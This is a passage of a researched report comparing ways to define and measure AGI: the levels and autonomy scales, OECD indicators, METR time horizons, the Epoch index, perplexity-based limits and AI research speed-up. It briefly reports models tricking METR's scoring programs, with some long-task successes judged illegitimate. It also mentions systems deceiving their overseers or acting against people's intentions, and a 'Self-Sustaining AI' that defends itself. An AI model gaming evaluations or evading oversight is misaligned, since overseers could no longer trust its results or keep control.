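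AI's financial effects so far look small outside the technology industry. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. This is evidence against widespread gains from AI, but only weak evidence about what AI can do. For example, competition could force companies to pass savings on to customers, which would keep margins flat, although it wouldn't so easily explain flat revenue per worker.

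Job losses would also be weak evidence that AI has the ability the charter's definition requires, because employment figures reflect what employers and customers choose. A call centre might replace half its staff with a chatbot that provides a worse service at a tenth of the cost. Employment can also rise while AI improves, if cheaper service leads companies to offer more of it.

### Whether economic value is a fair measure of intelligence

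The charter's definition has the advantage of using work that people already do and pay for. An economy contains an enormous variety of problems that nobody invented as a test, whereas a puzzle designer may choose tasks that happen to suit machines or people. Wages are also easier to observe than the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. A definition based on work is more useful than one based on games or memory tests to a government worried about unemployment or a company deciding what to build.

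However, economic value depends on much besides intelligence. Looking after a neighbour's children for pay is economically valuable work, but a parent earns nothing for doing the same at home. A skill also earns lower wages when more people have it, even if it remains just as difficult. Weighting tasks by wages would therefore give a system more credit for drafting contracts than for comforting a frightened child, though comforting the child may require more understanding of people.

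Another objection is that a phone earns its maker billions of dollars without being intelligent. This is a good argument against defining AGI by income, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did with a figure of $100 billion in profit. It is weaker against the charter's definition, because a phone helps people work but doesn't do most of the work in an economy itself.

The objection is harder to answer if it concerns thousands of machines instead of one. Phones, tractors, spreadsheets and many other inventions could each outperform people in a small part of the economy and together cover most of it. If they also ran without supervision, they could satisfy the charter's wording, although none of them could learn a new job. Requiring a single system, as Nilsson's emphasis on learning suggests, would exclude this collection. It would still allow a system that does every existing job but scores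 low on Chollet's measure because it learns new ones slowly.

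## Grading systems by performance, generality and autonomy

A yes-or-no definition of AGI puts a system that just misses the standard in the same class as a chess program. Several research groups therefore grade systems in steps. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the best-known scheme, grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It has a separate scale for how independently people let them work.

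### The six principles and the levels

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier ideas of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, whatever process it uses. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
- Consider both generality and performance.
- Require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
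- Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it out of the workplace.
- Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score automatically.
- Define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The levels have a narrow column, for systems built for a particular task or set of tasks, and a general column, for systems that handle a wide range of mental tasks:

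| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small jobs online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
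| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

A calculator is at Level 0 even though it beats everyone at arithmetic, because Morris and colleagues don't consider it AI. This is hard to reconcile with their first principle, since a calculator and the programs at Level 5 all outperform people but work differently.

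Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Finnish badly can do better than an unskilled person, who knows no Finnish, but to be Competent it must match the median person who can translate Finnish. It must also match the median programmer at programming and the median lawyer at law. If the list of tasks includes many such specialities, no human would qualify as a Competent AGI. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a single sample of educated adults, which is a much less demanding standard.

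Percentiles also work poorly for easy tasks. Nearly every adult who can read a clock reads it correctly, so a system that makes no mistakes ties with most of them and can't meaningfully reach the 99th percentile.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI best matched most earlier uses of "AGI", including Legg's idea of a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits the Emerging level.

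They matched OpenAI's charter to the Virtuoso level, which makes sense only if "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly all of them.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and Burnell and colleagues describe the levels as a first step. One unsettled question is whether to test a system under ideal conditions or as people use it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write good enough instructions. Their principle about potential supports the higher grade, yet they use this example to argue for testing performance in real use.

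### A jagged system and the meaning of "most tasks"

A general system gets a level if it meets that level's standard on most tasks. Suppose one system is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest, while a steadier one is at the 55th percentile on everything. Their grades depend on how the tester combines the results:

| Rule | Jagged system | Steady system |
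|---|---|---|
| Must meet the standard on more than half of tasks | Virtuoso | Competent |
| Must meet the standard on at least 90% of tasks | Emerging | Competent |
| Must meet the standard on average | Competent (67th percentile) | Competent (55th percentile) |
| Must meet the standard on every task | Emerging | Competent |

Raising the required share of tasks from 60% to 61% lowers the jagged system by three levels at once, because it meets the Competent, Expert and Virtuoso standards on exactly the same tasks. (The table assumes that the 20th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person.)

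*Levels of AGI* supports more than one of these verdicts. Its main definition requires a level of performance on "most" tasks, and it later requires passing "the majority" of a future benchmark. But a footnote gives the expected share as very high, though probably not 100%, with 90% only as an example. The paper also says that a few failures on tasks people can typically do are enough to show that a system is not AGI at a given level. The jagged system would be a Virtuoso AGI under the "most" tasks definition, but those few failures would keep it from being even a Competent one.

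The best rule depends on what the grade is for. A company that can send the system only the work it does well would prefer the jagged one. Someone who needs a system to run an office alone would be safer with the steady one, since bad bookkeeping could undo the benefit of excellent contracts. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers describe a model's mixture of levels in its documentation, which would help both users more than a single grade.

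*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter scale, requiring a minimum score in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. A system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests for that family. This prevents strengths from hiding weaknesses, but one badly designed set of tests could lower the rating of an otherwise excellent system. The level labelled "AGI" also requires sustained self-improvement without human help, so a system could match people at everything and still not qualify.

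### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy by how people and the system divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | General AI likely to make it practical | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed | No new risk |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | None needed | Loss of skills |
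| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging | Too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent | Emotional attachment to AI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts alone | Virtuoso or Superhuman | Pursuit of the wrong goals |

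Greater ability makes more autonomy practical, but people don't have to grant it. A teacher may ban a highly capable system from an exam so that students do their own work. The same model could be a consultant for one customer and an agent for another, so autonomy describes how a model is used more than the model itself.

People can also give a lot of autonomy to a system with little general ability. A spam filter deletes messages without anyone's approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives Waymo's self-driving cars a higher autonomy rating than ChatGPT-3.5, although the cars can do far fewer kinds of task. So when Morris and colleagues match levels to each kind of autonomy, they are predicting when that autonomy will work well, not setting limits on what people will try.

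Their Agent level also assumes that the system acts as people intend and consults them when it should. A company could remove human supervision from a system that does neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy generally undesirable because the people responsible lose control. They would accept it only for systems with well-contained effects, limited capabilities and reliably good behaviour.

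### The comparison with levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues hoped that their levels would be as useful as those for self-driving cars, which the Society of Automotive Engineers defines:

| Driving level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person does all the driving |
| 1 | One automated function helps the driver |
| 2 | Several functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged |
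| 3 | The car drives under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over |
| 4 | The car drives under specific conditions without needing a driver to intervene |
| 5 | The car drives under all conditions |

This scale classifies cars by who drives and when, not by how well the driving is done. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver may be safer than a badly made Level 4 car. The analogy therefore suits the autonomy levels much better than the performance levels. Morris and colleagues are unsure whether a Level 5 car would rate as Virtuoso or Superhuman, but they suspect the public would demand superhuman safety.

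The levels of driving automation are useful to regulators because they specify whether a person must pay attention. A hospital that knows a system performs at the 90th percentile on most tasks still doesn't know whether a doctor has to check its work. That depends on the task, how serious a mistake would be and how easily the doctor could notice one.

Driving is also one activity, and engineers can list the roads, weather and speeds that a car must handle, but there is no agreed list of tasks for a general system. Morris and colleagues accept that no list could be complete and propose a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks. New tasks would make it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but a system could lose its level because the test changed.

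### What other scales put in order

In July 2024 OpenAI shared five stages with its employees. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them, citing a document that Bloomberg obtained, and PYMNTS adds details from the same report:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents can spend several days acting for a user.
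4. Innovators can help to invent things.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and believed it was close to the second. The stages track different kinds of progress. Reasoners is defined by performance, Agents by how long a system can work, and Organizations by the scale of the work. None of the stages is called AGI, an omission Goldman (2024) notes in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. AGI, as the charter defines it, might arrive at any of the last three stages, depending on how much work the system could do. The final stage exceeds what most definitions mean by human-level ability, because no single person can do the work of a large organisation.

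*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, whereas the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale requires a system only to outperform every individual. Legg co-wrote both papers. The two standards are far apart, because a system could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still take longer to design an aircraft than a company with 10,000 engineers, unless many copies of the system worked together.

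The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, arranges abilities by how hard they are for AI. Its 2025 indicators consist of nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

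| Level | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

A core group of 30 specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. They used test results where these existed and expert judgement for abilities that lack formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction. No rating is above 3, partly because the group put what AI could already do in the lower levels and what it could not yet do in the upper ones. A 3 therefore does not mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability.

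The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises "outperforms 100% of humans" as too abstract to measure and suggests Level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This benchmark doesn't fit the OECD's own description of AGI as matching human cognitive and social abilities, because two of the scales are about robots and physical manipulation. The ratings also cover the best systems in each field, not one system. The game-playing program AlphaZero is an example of Level 3 creativity, while the 3 for language is based on language models. Nine separate programs that each reached Level 5 on a different scale would therefore fill the OECD's table with 5s, even though none of them was general.

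The OECD planned its first update of the indicators for early 2026, and its team told the European Commission's Futurium site that its two priorities for the year were keeping them current and linking them to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* links the indicators to jobs by calculating the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires. It finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest in work that depends on judgement, responsibility and understanding people. But ratings from 2024 would be poor evidence about AI in late 2026, since they predate all the models in the ARC-AGI-3 results.

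Kasirzadeh and Gabriel focus on generality and object to treating it as a choice between narrow and general. Siri and a chess computer are both narrow in Morris and colleagues' table, although Siri can do many more things. Forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how narrow or general it is, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six grades:

| Grade | Range of tasks |
|---|---|
| G.0 | None |
| G.1 | One specific task |
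| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks |
| G.3 | Several fields that use different mental abilities |
| G.4 | The majority of human mental fields |
| G.5 | Every human mental task |

They combine this with grades, also from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue:

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
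|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These profiles distinguish systems that would otherwise receive the same grade. Claude and ChatGPT have the same generality, but Claude can use a web browser, so it can do more without a person's help. The profiles also show which precautions matter, because a self-driving car's mistake can injure someone immediately, while a mistake by AlphaGo can only lose a game.

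The middle of the generality scale is coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and much stronger later models could both be at G.3, and moving to G.4 depends on how someone counts the "majority". A shared definition of "agent" would also help. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that the term still has no standard definition, and they treat being an agent as a matter of degree.

### Whether abilities arrive in one order

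Performance levels on any single task have a natural order, since a system at the 99th percentile is also above the 50th. Stages that describe different abilities are in order only if AI systems happen to acquire those abilities in that sequence.

OpenAI's stages suggest that AI will work independently for days before it helps to invent things, but the evidence for this order is mixed. AlphaZero found surprising new strategies for board games in 2017, years before ChatGPT, and couldn't hold a conversation. By late 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and had converted a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. Yet none of the models that Epoch AI tested in November met the standard it sets for its own staff's work.

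A defender of the stages could reply that AI needed to work independently for a long time to get its results in mathematics, so the Agents stage came first there. If so, AI may go through the stages in order within each field but be at different stages in different fields. A single stage number for a whole company would then be a poor guide to what its models can do in a given field.

The OECD's experts also disagree about the order of abilities. They put eliminating hallucinations (invented facts) at Level 5 on the knowledge scale but critically evaluating knowledge at Level 3 on the metacognition scale, an inconsistency the OECD acknowledges. The order isn't strict even within a scale, since language models received a 3 for language despite lacking some of the abilities listed at that level.

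### Grading by consequence

Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it is good at ethical reasoning. An overall level would not reveal this combination. Another approach is to classify systems by what they could do to the world. Hendrycks and colleagues describe seven types:

| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
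| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself |
| AGI | Match the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult |
| Recursive AI | Do all the work of creating much better AI systems without human input |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human mental performance in nearly every field |
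| Replacement AI | Do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

They note that some of these types could come before or after AGI, so the numbering in their paper is not a timetable. A dangerous system could come first because it needs only some human abilities. Cyberwarfare AI must be good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but it doesn't need to judge music or remember a story for a week, both of which count toward the AGI Score. It might not even need to match a human expert, since a program that breaks into one system in a thousand could still do enormous damage if it cheaply tries a million.

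Other dangers could come later because they require more than mental ability. Pandemic AI has to produce a pathogen as well as design one, so an AGI without access to a laboratory might not qualify. This is only limited reassurance, because a person with a laboratory could produce the pathogen instead. Replacement AI would probably come after AGI, since it also needs robots and low costs.

Under these definitions, a system could arguably be superintelligent without being AGI. It could be far better than people in nearly every field but unable to form lasting memories, which would limit its AGI Score to 90%.

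AI companies' safety frameworks use similar categories to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) modeled its levels on laboratory biosafety levels. As Morris and colleagues explain, each level specifies which dangerous capabilities a model may have and what precautions the company should take, and the leading models of the time were at the second level. The 2025 revisions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set thresholds for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model can reach one of these thresholds without reaching the others or being AGI.

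Such thresholds are more useful than a general level for choosing precautions. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the company can restrict biology questions and protect the model from theft, regardless of how the model scores on shape rotation. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks mainly at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. That may be reasonable for systems that deceive the people in charge of them, but a jagged system could pose a serious biological risk while its overall grade is still Emerging.

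Thresholds based on consequences also have drawbacks. Whether a model meets one depends partly on the world, since a model that can break into most hospitals' computer systems this year may be able to break into few after the hospitals update their software. The same ability can be used for defence. Genewein and colleagues report that AI found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. And a company cannot set a threshold for a danger that no one has thought of.

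Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each increase. Such limits on general ability might slow the development of a system whose dangers nobody had predicted, but they could miss one that was exceptional at virology and ordinary at everything else.

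## Continuous measures of progress

Limits on general ability, like those Altman and Brockman proposed, need a measure that still works as models improve. Researchers can track the length of the tasks a model finishes, its combined score on many benchmarks, how well it predicts text, or how much it speeds up AI research. None of these measures has a set threshold for AGI, so people can use them to follow progress without agreeing on a definition.

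### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
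2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.
3. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

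P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026, METR put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two points give b = 2/3, and the curve then predicts the rest:

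| Length of task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 86% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a time horizon of 44 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

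The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often take it to be how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

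The human completion times are those of someone new to the project. A programmer who has worked on a project for years might fix in 20 minutes what takes a new contractor two hours, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of the experienced programmer's day.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives most of these estimates, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the one for Opus 4.6:

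| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 succeeded on most of the tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate where its curve falls. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

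METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The week is a rough figure because the human times for the added tasks are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in a METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in its title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

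The choice of tasks affects the trend as well. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that it does, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can therefore stay steady while the rate at which models improve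 changes.

### AGI relative to a time limit

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a definition of AGI that resembles a time horizon. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as answering a short question about a document, and a one-month AGI at planning a product launch. This definition makes AGI a matter of degree, measured by the largest t for which a system qualifies.

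METR's horizon can't be directly substituted for t in Ngo's definition. METR's tasks are mostly about software, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, and METR expects horizons on economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Ngo also requires the system to beat experts, whereas METR measures how often it succeeds and excludes failed human attempts when estimating task lengths.

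METR's own results suggest that a model's time horizon on software can be longer than the t for which it is a t-AGI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which presumably takes much less than a week. If tasks that depend on judgement are common enough, a model with a one-week horizon on software may therefore be a t-AGI only for a much smaller t.

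### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike time horizons, which require tasks that people have done, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) requires only benchmark scores. It combines them using item-response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 90% on an easy exam, so the theory estimates the exams' difficulty and the students' ability together.

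Epoch AI uses a version with two parameters for each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to take every benchmark, provided enough of them overlap. Here are two invented benchmarks:

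| Benchmark | D | α | Model at 150 | Model at 169 | Model at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 140 | 0.2 | 88% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Hard | 170 | 0.1 | 12% | 48% | 60% |

The easy benchmark no longer separates the two best models, but the hard one does. The index can therefore keep measuring progress after any one benchmark saturates, as long as someone keeps making harder ones.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain takes roughly four months, but this one came about two months after Astra's release. Epoch AI also finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, around the time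 companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

A point on the index has meaning only within the index. Adding 100 to every C and D would leave all the predictions the same, so a score of 174 is not a percentage, and a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150. The scale also has no human score to mark where AGI would be. A small lead, such as five points, may not mean much either, because Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, spans almost seven points, from 151.5 to 158.4.

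The formula also gives each model a single capability, which hides jaggedness. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra was ahead overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable was better at programming. Epoch's figure for Astra had risen from 166 to 169 by November, presumably because Epoch refits the index with new results. A high score does not guarantee good work, since the top two models in November both failed Hong's test on Epoch's own tasks.

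### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, with lower values indicating better predictions. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, or loss. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

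*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training models to predict text, and that companies should use perplexity to compare their models. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on private text from the company's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

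Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, using natural logarithms), but he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, defined by perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The passage appears in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Altman and Brockman suggested using Pachocki's measure for their own limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, their proposal of 30 November.

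Perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies' models because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to a limit on perplexity per token than they are. Measuring per character would fix this.

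Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but gave three reasons why it makes a poor limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out these reasons in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

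Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse with very little effort and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as using training data that makes the model slightly worse at predicting the test text.

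Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models regardless of perplexity. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The same may not be true, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their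 models.

Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, since slowing some progress is better than slowing none. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then might improve their models very quickly once the limit was lifted or someone broke it. So they would also restrict work on pretraining methods.

The recent acceleration in OpenAI's figures is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. A sevenfold acceleration in loss may partly mean that OpenAI has returned to improving pretraining after neglecting it, and it does not mean that models are getting better seven times as fast.

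### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become very fast. METR investigated this at Anthropic and published a heavily redacted report in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI has roughly doubled since then. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

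The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this estimate in its November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update starts from METR's guess that AI is responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration, with the rest due to other causes, such as more computing power, and concludes that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times. This is roughly 2^0.8, which assumes that the effects of the different causes multiply. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top.

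A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the group published in 2025. All the update's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it, even if those researchers were the best in the world. In August, the most bullish forecaster put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

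The group had already stopped relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon would let AI replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after six months, five times after a year and nine times after 18 months.

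These estimates have several weak points. METR studied one company, outsiders can't check the redacted parts, and the 80% is a guess. If AI were responsible for only half of the acceleration, its own speed-up would be a factor of 1.4. Calling progress "twice as fast" on the ECI also assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which the formula doesn't guarantee. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors in their modelling, although they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

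The extrapolation also assumes that no bottlenecks will slow progress. METR found none at Anthropic, but it also found that no model could design a useful evaluation, so evaluation design might become one. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people still did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. Making the AI better at its share would not speed research up further. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring, among other things, the share of research that AI performs, but for the same reason that share does not show how much faster research is going.

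### Turning a measure into a threshold

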